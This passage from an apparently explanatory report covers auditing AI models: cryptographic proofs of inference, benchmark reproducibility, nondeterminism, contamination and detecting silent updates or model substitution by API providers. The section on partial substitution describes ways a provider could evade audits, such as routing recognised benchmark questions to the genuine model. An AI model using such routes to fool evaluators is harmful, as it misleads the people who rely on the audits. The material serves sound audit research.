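| zkLLM (2024) | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run of the model | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
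| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |

The systems ran on different machines, so the times are only roughly comparable. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time taken to make a proof might leak information about the weights.

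At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would take about two and a half hours to prove the answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each, and the proofs would fill 19 GB. That is practical for an audit, although proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than a long conversation contains. By default, it checks only one token of each reply, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer but not for an essay. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard.

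Both new systems also prove statements about a whole-number version of the model, whereas models normally run on approximate decimal arithmetic, whose results vary slightly with the hardware and the workload. Solberg reports that the most likely token in FlashProve's version differed from the original's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the two versions disagree at 7% of positions, independently at each one, they will agree throughout fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number version's first choice at every token. An auditor would therefore have to test the whole-number version, and the developer would have to serve that version for the proof to cover what users get.

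*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a check that needs much less computation. The developer commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals only those along one path through the network. This takes milliseconds, but the developer also has to reveal the weights along that path.

The developer has to run the model on the test questions to make any of these proofs, so the developer sees the questions. The proofs suit public benchmarks, or questions the auditor is willing to use only once. To keep a test secret, the auditor still needs an enclave or a copy of the weights.

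### Does accountability require published code?

In *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article, Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision was fair. People may be unable to predict from the code what a program will do, or to tell whether the published program made a particular decision. Publication is often unnecessary because an agency can use cryptography to commit to its rules in advance and later prove, without revealing them, that it applied the same rules to everyone. Publishing the rules can also do harm, for example by helping tax cheats avoid an audit.

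FlashProve makes the second half of the argument much more practical, since it can prove which weights produced an answer without revealing them. But enclaves work only if the software running inside them, apart from the model, is public. Google's pilot shows that outsiders who can't inspect and rebuild that software have to trust whoever wrote it. Kroll and colleagues seem right that a developer doesn't need to publish the model, as long as it publishes the software that does the checking.

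Proof that a developer followed the same procedure for everyone is also less useful with a trained model than with written rules. A proof could show that the same weights ranked every job applicant, but those weights might consistently mark down graduates of women's colleges. Detecting that bias takes a well-chosen test or a study of the model's internals.

### Tasks that still need people inside

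Enclaves are ready for one kind of audit today, which is running a fixed, secret test on a model small enough for a single GPU. The largest models have more than a trillion parameters and need many GPUs. Trask and colleagues list encrypted GPU clusters as future work, and the 2024 pilot's team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could leak secrets.

Enclaves suit manual probing less well, because each question depends on the last answer and both parties must approve all the code they run. If every change took 28 minutes to approve, as in the 2024 pilot, a hundred changes would take almost 47 hours. The parties could instead approve an interactive program once, but the developer would have to be sure that no series of questions could extract the weights. White-box tools could run in an enclave in the same way, though none of the pilots tried this. For now, remote tools on the developer's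 computers are more practical for such work, if the auditor accepts that the developer will see the questions.

Audits of a whole company still require people inside it. An auditor investigating a security breach has to ask who knew about it and why nobody acted. Cryptography helps only a little, even with written records. An enclave could search a company's incident reports without revealing them and sign its findings, but the hash in the signed statement would identify only the files the company supplied. To find out whether the company had left any out, the auditor would have to talk to the people who wrote the reports.

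## Can someone else reproduce a benchmark result?

Benchmarks are test sets for comparing models. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 80% of 500 mathematics questions correctly. An outsider might want to rerun the test to see whether they get the same score. They might also want to know whether the model is good at mathematics beyond those 500 questions, which requires new ones. Or they might want to explain the score, for example by finding which part of the training made the model good at mathematics.

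A rerun needs the same model version, questions, prompts, settings and scoring program. A new test also needs the same model version, but outsiders can write their own questions if the developer's claim is clear enough to test. An explanation usually needs the most access, often including the model's activations or training data.

A rerun can produce the same score even if the conclusion drawn from that score is false. If the model had memorised the 500 questions, it would score about 80% every time but might still be poor at mathematics. The Association for Computing Machinery calls a rerun with the original materials "reproducibility" and a test with independently developed materials "replicability". Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) note in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software* that other fields use the two words differently.

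### Three problems with closed models

Michaelov and colleagues describe three problems that researchers face with closed models, which they call versioning, credit assignment and information restriction.

The same model name may refer to a different model next month, because many names are aliases that the provider can point to a newer version at any time. Some providers also offer snapshots, fixed versions with their own identifiers. GPT-4o, for example, had three, dated May, August and November 2024. Versions can differ a lot. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Naming a snapshot solves the versioning problem only while the provider keeps it available and unchanged.

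The credit assignment problem is that outsiders can't tell whether a result came from the model or from another part of the product. Michaelov and colleagues see no reliable way for outsiders to solve this, but the provider could offer the bare model, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3. Without that access, testers can measure the product as a whole but can't say why it did better than another.

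The last problem is that closed models usually return only text, while many tests need probabilities. To find out whether a model understands the physical world, a researcher might give it a story about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills a sweater with something instead. The researcher then checks whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if it would have chosen neither word. Asking the model for these probabilities doesn't work, because it can't look them up and its answer may not match them. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now withdrawn, that reports the probability of whatever word the user chooses.

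They conclude that the kind of model limits what researchers can claim:

| What the researcher wants to show | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| That some system can do a task at all | Enough | Enough |
| A solution that others can check for themselves | Enough | Enough |
| How well a model performs | Only if the versioning problem is solved | Enough |
| That one model is better than another | Only if the versioning and credit assignment problems are solved | Enough |
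| Why a model behaves as it does, judging from its outputs | Only if all three problems are solved | Enough |
| Why a model behaves as it does, judging from its internals | Not enough | Sometimes enough, but may also need training data or code |

Closed models are good enough for the first two purposes because each requires only one success. For example, if a closed model produces a correct mathematical proof, mathematicians can check the proof without running the model again.

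Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible, and not to choose a closed one just because of its reported scores. This is sensible for studying language models in general, but an auditor who wants to know whether a particular closed chatbot is safe has to test that chatbot and accept that the result applies to one version on one date. Michaelov and colleagues also accept the use of closed models in research on how deployed systems affect people and what harm they may do.

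### How results go out of date

In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) repeatedly gave several GPT models the same prompts over 18 months. The task was to predict various compounds' bandgaps, which determine how well a material conducts electricity. They compared each model's error on each date with its average error over the period. The largest deviation was 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a fine-tuned GPT model, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

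Venugopal and colleagues trace the 43% to a change on 20 November 2024, the date of one of the GPT-4o snapshots. The jump therefore probably came from a switch of version, and naming an older snapshot in the test would probably have avoided it. The smaller deviations are harder to interpret because the researchers allowed a little randomness in the models' answers, so some of the variation may be chance.

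Providers also withdraw models altogether. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight open models, run through a commercial service, by how consistently they described the structure of a prompt. Sarkar took the measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and the service withdrew four of the eight models on 15 July. When Sarkar checked in August, ten of the fifteen models named anywhere in the study were gone.

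Anyone with the weights of a withdrawn open model can still run it, given enough computing power, though perhaps not with the service's exact settings. When the provider of a closed model withdraws it, outsiders can no longer run it. Sarkar kept the 293 raw outputs, so other researchers can still check much of the analysis, but they can't repeat the measurements.

Attempts to reproduce a result often fail because the original researchers did not share complete code or data. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 studies of language models from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed at first to come with complete code and data. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run, so the other 13 failed before the behaviour of a closed model could matter. The team could not fully reproduce any of the five, though two seemed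 partly reproducible.

Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, checked 640 papers for obstacles to reproduction but didn't try to rerun the experiments. Only 13.3% had none. About 36% lacked complete, working code, and a similar share had legal or access restrictions, such as reliance on a proprietary model. Versioning problems, such as not specifying the version of a model or program, rose from none of seven papers in 2020 to 40.8% of 169 in 2025. The trend is uncertain because the later papers came mostly from three top conferences and the earlier ones from a wider range of sources.

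Some conferences award badges to papers whose code and data are available or have passed a check. Siddiq and colleagues found versioning problems in 17 of the 34 badged papers from 2025. A reviewer who runs the code just before the conference may not notice that it specifies the "latest" version of a model, because that version still works.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

A setting called temperature controls the randomness in a language model's output. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable next token, so the same weights and prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice they often don't.

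For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. At temperature zero, the model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

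The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A language model adds up a huge number of products for every token.

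Thinking Machines found that parallel processing is not the main reason the order changes from one run to the next. It repeated the same multiplication of two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on one graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time. Many people, including Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attribute the change to parallel processing because the many parts of a graphics processor may finish in a different order each time.

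The main cause is batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on how many requests there are. The answer to one user's question can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The rest of the output then builds on the different word. A model that reasons at length before answering has many more chances to diverge, and may reach a different answer.

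Thinking Machines' remedy is to make the program add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The change also slows the model down. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

This remedy works on one type of hardware, but different processors may still add in different orders or round differently. Yuan and colleagues ran four open-weight models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's score on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. With a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits, its score was always the same. They therefore recommend 32-bit arithmetic for anyone who relies on a single run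 at temperature zero.

Calculating with more digits makes differences between processors rare but doesn't rule them out. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested Yuan and colleagues' 32-bit method on three types of Nvidia processor. The three did not all produce exactly the same numbers in any of seven test calculations. Cooper and colleagues then fixed the order of the additions and avoided the specialised circuits whose rounding varies between processors. With these changes, all seven calculations matched exactly, and the model ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with the earlier method. Their fix covers the layers that do most of the arithmetic, but some other parts of the model could still give different results.

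Users of a closed model can't choose the batch size, number format or processor, and the provider rarely discloses them, so users can't expect a rerun to match word for word. They have to decide how much the score can differ before the result no longer counts as reproduced.

### How much a score can vary by chance

The 500 questions in the test are a sample of all the questions the developer could have asked. If the model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on 500 questions, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If the questions are a random sample, the model's true success rate on questions of this kind is probably within about 3.5 points of 80%.

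Suppose another tester writes 500 new questions of the same kind and the model gets 78%. This doesn't contradict the first result. Both scores are uncertain, so the difference between them has a larger standard error, about 2.5 points. The scores could easily differ by four points even if the model hadn't changed.

A rerun on the same 500 questions should vary less, because the difficulty of the questions doesn't change. Suppose the model always gets 350 of them right and 50 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 100. Its average is still 80%, but the standard deviation is only √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions, or one percentage point. Even so, about 9% of reruns would score at least two points lower than the first run. Yuan and colleagues found similar variation on MATH500, a mathematics test with 500 questions. With the 16-bit format, the standard deviation across their 12 combinations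 was between 0.8 and 1.6 points, depending on the model.

Testers can learn more if they have the original answers as well as the score. On a 500-question test, a drop of two percentage points means the model got ten fewer questions right. Perhaps 30 answers changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. If the model is the same, each change is as likely to go one way as the other, and a split at least this uneven happens about 20% of the time. But if the same drop came from only ten changed answers, all from right to wrong, the probability of such an uneven split is 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%. The tester should then suspect that something about the model or the test is different.

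Small tests are much less reliable. AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes a model's score by more than three percentage points. Rankings based on small tests are even less reliable than the scores, because every model's score is uncertain. Sarkar recalculated the ranking of eight models thousands of times, each time drawing a new random sample from the same prompts. The last-place model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but the first-place model stayed first in only 68%. The first-place model had completed only three prompts, while the second-place model had completed 22.

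Analysis choices can also change a ranking. Sarkar had measured some models more than once and needed a rule for combining the results. Two reasonable rules gave different figures for four of the eight models, and three models changed rank.

### Has the model seen the questions?

Contamination means that test questions, perhaps with their answers, were in the model's training data. Rerunning the benchmark can't detect it, and having the weights isn't enough to establish whether it occurred, because they contain no list of the texts the model was trained on.

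Outsiders can look for indirect signs of contamination. They can give the model the first half of a benchmark question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. They can also compare its scores on old questions with its scores on questions that were unpublished when it was trained. A large drop on the new questions suggests contamination, though they may simply be harder.

Both kinds of evidence played a part in a 2025 dispute over Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Researchers had found that these models improved on mathematics tests even when further training rewarded answers at random. Some thought the training brought out skills the models already had. Others suspected that the models had memorised test questions, and showed that one model could often complete questions from MATH500 but not from a newer test. Alibaba had not released the training data, so outsiders couldn't search it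 for the questions.

Testers can check whether a benchmark's questions were in the training data of a fully open model such as Olmo 3, which Ai2 released in November 2025 along with intermediate versions from its training. They can then remove any questions they find and recalculate the score. If the model answered 400 of 500 questions correctly, including all 60 that were in the data, its score would fall from 80% to about 77% (340/440). Testers can also compare versions of the model from before and after it was trained on those questions.

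Even then, a search for exact wording will miss translated or rephrased questions, and a more thorough search takes a lot of computing because the training data is so large. A tester with a fully open model can find contamination and estimate its effect, but may not find all of it. For closed and open-weight models, testing with new questions is usually the best check.

Training on material similar to a test can also raise a model's score, even if none of the questions are the same. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Large companies have an advantage because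 their models appear in more comparisons, which gives them more of this data. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third.

### Publishing only the best score

In the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena and published the top scorer. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena let only a few companies do this.

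To see how much luck can affect a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. But a developer who published only the higher score would still have ranked four places above where the lower score would have put them.

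The advantage grows with the number of attempts. If the margin of error is a 95% interval, the standard deviation of each score is about ten points. The best of 27 independent scores is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so a developer who submitted 27 identical models could expect the best to score about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues ran simulations in which the variants could differ in quality, but they report the results inconsistently. They give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

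Some of the gain may be real, because a developer who tests different variants may find one that people prefer. The researchers submitted two variants of another model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, and part of that gap may reflect a difference in quality. Singh and colleagues also accept that there are good reasons to test unreleased models in private. They acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. But regardless of who employs them, choosing the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates the winner's quality.

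Llama 4 also showed that the model on a leaderboard may not be the one the public gets. Meta advertised the Arena score of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, but it released the weights of a different version, so anyone who downloaded them to check the score was testing the wrong model. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Readers could then take into account how many variants a company had tested.

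### What a repeatable report must contain

Most of what another tester needs is cheap to record during the test and hard to recover afterwards.

| What to publish | Why another tester needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact snapshot, or for open weights the source, the download date and a hash of the files | An alias may refer to another model later |
| The full prompts, including the system prompt and any text that software adds | Small changes in wording can change the answers |
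| The temperature and other decoding settings, the limits on length and time, and the tools the model could use | Default settings differ between providers and can change |
| The date, the service used and, where known, the processor, number format, batch size and software versions | The same weights can give different answers on another system |
| The questions, the scoring code and the rules for handling failed or repeated runs | Different scoring rules can give different results for the same answers |
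| Every raw output, with the number of runs and the uncertainty of the score | Others can check the scoring and compare answers even after the model is gone |
| The number of variants and settings tried, with all their scores | Readers can tell whether the result is the best of many |

Some details that affect a benchmark result are easy to miss. Cooper and colleagues found that the software for one Llama model inserts the current date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the prompts changed, and this alone caused up to 37.6% of them to produce different answers on different processors. A report that gave only the text the researchers typed would not have shown the cause.

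Testers can also mistake the effects of time and length limits for properties of the model. An earlier version of Sarkar's study reported that two Chinese companies' models were inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew the claim after noticing that the test program timed out after 60 seconds, which may have been too short for models that reason at length. In a further check of 11 models, eight failed to produce a usable answer with a limit of 1,500 tokens but succeeded with 8,000.

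Programmers often leave out even the simplest details. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) used an automatic tool to check 200 open-source programs that rely on language models. The tool found that 36% of the programs didn't specify a fixed model version in at least one place where they should have, and 36.5% didn't always set the temperature. Most of these programs are working applications rather than research code, but anyone who evaluates a model with similar code will have the same problem.

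Publishing everything exposes the questions to future contamination, which is a serious drawback. Benchmark developers can publish some of the questions as examples and keep the rest for future tests. They can also publish a hash of the hidden questions and the raw outputs, and show the files themselves only to reviewers who agree to keep them secret.

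## Is the model being served the one that was evaluated?

A sound benchmark score or safety evaluation may not describe the product people use today, because the provider may have changed the product since the test without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that affects its behaviour and that the provider does not disclose with a named version and date.

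### What can change behind a name

A provider can change the weights by training the model further, replacing it with another, or quantising it, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory and money. But a product can change even if its weights stay the same. Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot refuses 97% of requests for help with making weapons, mostly because of a filter. If the provider then loosens the filter because customers complain that it blocks chemistry homework, the 97% figure no longer describes the product. New system prompts, tools, or rules for routing questions between a large model and a small one can have similar effects.

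Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) recalls that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. At the worst point, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On three occasions that year, altered system prompts affected the answers xAI's Grok gave users on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

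### Snapshots and aliases

The name "deepseek-chat" is an alias, so DeepSeek can point it to a newer version at any time. The company has offered a model under this name since May 2024, and its release notes list ten releases behind it over nineteen months. DeepSeek announced these releases, but if a paper reports a score for "deepseek-chat" without a date, the score could come from any of the ten.

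Aliases let customers use the latest model without changing their software. Anyone who relies on an evaluation needs a snapshot, though even that may fix only the weights. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own interface does not, so the same GPT-5 snapshot can behave differently on each. The hosting companies Together AI and Groq both serve OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI discloses the numerical precision it uses, which is 4-bit.

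### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions worth up to 37 points. The questions cover version names, records of changes, retirement of old models, and whether published evaluations can be linked to the models on sale. They also scored seven hosts (companies that run other developers' models) on four other questions. They used only public documents and ordinary customer access, mostly from around May 2026.

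The nine developers averaged 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. OpenAI had the most, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Six of the seven hosts met three of the four hosting criteria, and the other met two. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| What the developer does | How many |
|---|---|
| Offers model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public record of changes | 8 of 9 |
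| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents snapshots that users can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags changes that matter for safety in its record of changes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated for safety | 1 of 9, and only in part |
| Lets an outsider tie a response to the evaluation that describes it | 0 of 9 |
| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |

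The main problem is therefore that evaluation results aren't clearly linked to the model version customers use, rather than a lack of evaluations. OpenAI's 40-page report on GPT-5, for example, gives detailed safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but OpenAI doesn't specify in the report which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to providing this link. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, it states that it evaluated the final released snapshot, but some of the results for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions.

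Naming the snapshot would still leave outsiders relying on the provider's word, because the provider also supplies the version name returned with each response. Replicate, a model host, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents. Abraham and Bucknall think this lets an evaluator verify that the model is identical to the one tested. That seems too strong, since a customer must still trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash. Proof would require something like a signed statement from a secure enclave.

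One rater scored all the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. The co-author did not score the companies independently, so it is unclear how closely two raters would agree. The scores of zero are probably the most reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. Meta's low total is less certain, since its interface was open only to selected users for part of the study. The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score isn't evidence that a company secretly changed anything.

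### Comparing a service with public weights

If a model's weights are public, outsiders can run it themselves and compare its answers with those of a commercial service. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the answers never matched exactly over 100 queries, even with randomness switched off. Auditors therefore have to compare how often different answers occur.

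Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a two-sample test to check whether a service's answers match those of the reference weights. A two-sample test is a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the reference weights and from the service. The test compares the similarity of answers within each set with the similarity between the two sets.

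Suppose a question has a one-word answer, and the reference model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the reference model agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the service agree with probability 0.5, and so does a pair with one answer from each source. The distance between the two sources is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the service answered in the same proportions as the reference model, the distance would be 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.68 = 0. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same character or token.

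Two samples from the same model will differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the auditor can draw many pairs of samples from the reference model and calculate the distance between the samples in each pair. If the distance between a sample from the service and one from the reference model is greater than 99% of these distances, the auditor rejects the claim that the two models are the same, with a 1% risk of a false alarm.

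In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies sold access to four of Meta's Llama models. Each endpoint was a single model sold by one company. The researchers compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged it only if it differed from both. They flagged 11 of the 31, whereas a 1% false alarm rate would produce fewer than one flag on average by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every Perplexity endpoint failed every test. On one test, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about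 as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

A flag doesn't show that a company was cheating its customers, because quantisation, a watermark or a mistake in the decoding settings could cause one. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference model's, which could mean the company used a lower temperature than the researchers had requested. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The team says it did not share the work with any of the companies before publication.

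### Partial substitution and honest differences

A dishonest provider can make detection much harder by using a different model for only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from a quantised version. When 20% came from the quantised version, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. On smaller models, the test usually failed to detect quantisation even when every answer came from the quantised version.

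Other simple checks were no better. Programs trained to tell a quantised model's writing from the original's were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Llama 3 70B and its 8-bit version scored almost the same on a general knowledge benchmark, at 78.2% and 77.8%. Asking a model what it is reveals its family at best, and a system prompt can instruct it to claim another identity. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

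A test strict enough to catch small differences will wrongly flag some honest providers, because they choose their own temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repeating words. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) allowed for a range of such settings and found that Gao and colleagues' test could then no longer detect a 10% substitution. The test also failed in a separate check with ten answers per prompt and up to a quarter of the answers replaced.

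Mei and colleagues at the company TokenRhythm Technologies propose looking for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. For each token in an answer, they calculate s = −log p, where p is the probability the claimed model gives it. They also use the model's probabilities to calculate H, the expected value of s, and σ², its variance. The score for the whole answer is z = Σ(s − H)/√(Σσ²), the number of standard deviations by which the answer is more surprising than expected.

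An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the researchers adjust the assumed temperature until the scores centre on zero. They then count the answers that still score above 3. For short answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, they flagged a service if it had more than 7 such answers out of 200.

On 26 endpoints that the researchers classified as honest, the false alarm rate never exceeded 7%. When a substitute model gave 10% of the answers, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and required two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

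The method did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. When Alibaba's own platform supplied that release's answers, the method caught the substitution at most 7% of the time on long replies, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. This is a serious weakness for checking whether an evaluation still applies, because a provider's update is more likely to be closely related to the old model than unrelated to it.

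The purpose of the test also determines which differences count as honest. A customer who suspects fraud wants the test to ignore a new system prompt, but someone who relies on a safety evaluation needs to know about it. One endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and Mei and colleagues' method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. It would be wrong to accuse the provider of substitution on this basis, but the flags would be a useful warning that the safety evaluation may not apply.

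*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) estimates the share of a provider's answers that come from a substitute model. The researchers request random digits or strings, because models show different biases when producing them. Suppose 2% of the genuine model's replies look unusual, compared with 62% of the substitute's and 20% of the suspect service's. The share of replaced answers is then (0.20 − 0.02)/(0.62 − 0.02), or 30%. When 30% of answers were replaced, the method detected 85% of substitutions between distinguishable models, with 1.7% false alarms. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers selling the same model, which the researchers attribute to differences in quantisation and software rather than substitution.

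Their method compares a service with a trusted one and doesn't need the model's weights, so an auditor can use it to check a reseller of a closed model against the developer's own interface. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models, in which about 46% of endpoints failed an identity test. One endpoint advertised as GPT-5 appeared to be running GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

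### Why closed models are harder to check

If the developer of a closed model also serves it, outsiders have no independent copy to compare it with. They can record the model's answers today and look for changes later, but this won't reveal whether the served model has differed from the evaluated one since the first day.

Monitoring for changes has become very cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These vary a little between requests, so the method compares averages. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

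They monitored 189 endpoints for varying periods over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models. Users might have expected these models to stay fixed, as a downloaded copy does, but a hosted copy may change. The 33 endpoints at OpenAI and xAI showed only one suspected change in total.

The probability method works only where the provider reveals probabilities, as 23% of endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter did. In 2026, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues published a method that needs only text. It uses "border inputs", for which two candidates for the first token are so nearly tied that either may appear even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the model can break the tie. The researchers find border inputs by sending many short inputs three times each and keeping those whose replies differ. They then record 50 replies to each of five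 border inputs and later request three more for each to compare.

If both tokens are equally likely, three new replies will match a quarter of the time even if the model hasn't changed. The chance that this happens with all five inputs is (1/4)^5, or about 0.1%, so an auditor who sees it has good reason to suspect a change. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 a year for an average endpoint in the researchers' sample. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The researchers found no border inputs on about a fifth of the endpoints they searched, and the method doesn't work if the provider hides the start of the model's reasoning.

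Neither method shows the cause of a change or whether it matters. New hardware might trigger an alarm even though the model is as safe as before. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. A serious change could also go unnoticed. If a provider removes the filter that blocks questions about weapons, the reply to the letter "x" may stay the same. Auditors can reduce this risk by repeating some of the original safety questions, although a provider could learn to recognise them.

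Border inputs also work best at the lowest temperature, but *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) says that outside auditors typically can't control the service's sampling settings. An evaluator who tests a closed model before its release could help by recording its answers to border inputs and safety questions, then giving the public product the same prompts and comparing the answers. Both tests would need the same filters and settings, and matching answers would still not prove that the two systems were identical.

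### When should a change be reported?

Laws and company policies often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either term clearly. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

- **Capability trigger:** the provider must evaluate the system again if a change raises its benchmark scores beyond a set threshold, significantly alters what it refuses to do, or gives it a dangerous ability it did not have.
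- **Drift trigger:** the provider must update its documentation if the system's answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a set amount.
- **Component trigger:** the provider must log any change to the system prompt, filters, routing, tools or similar parts within a fixed period.

The provider that loosened its weapons filter would have to log the change under the component trigger. If refusals then fell from 97% to 80%, the capability trigger might also require a new evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall don't settle where the thresholds should be.

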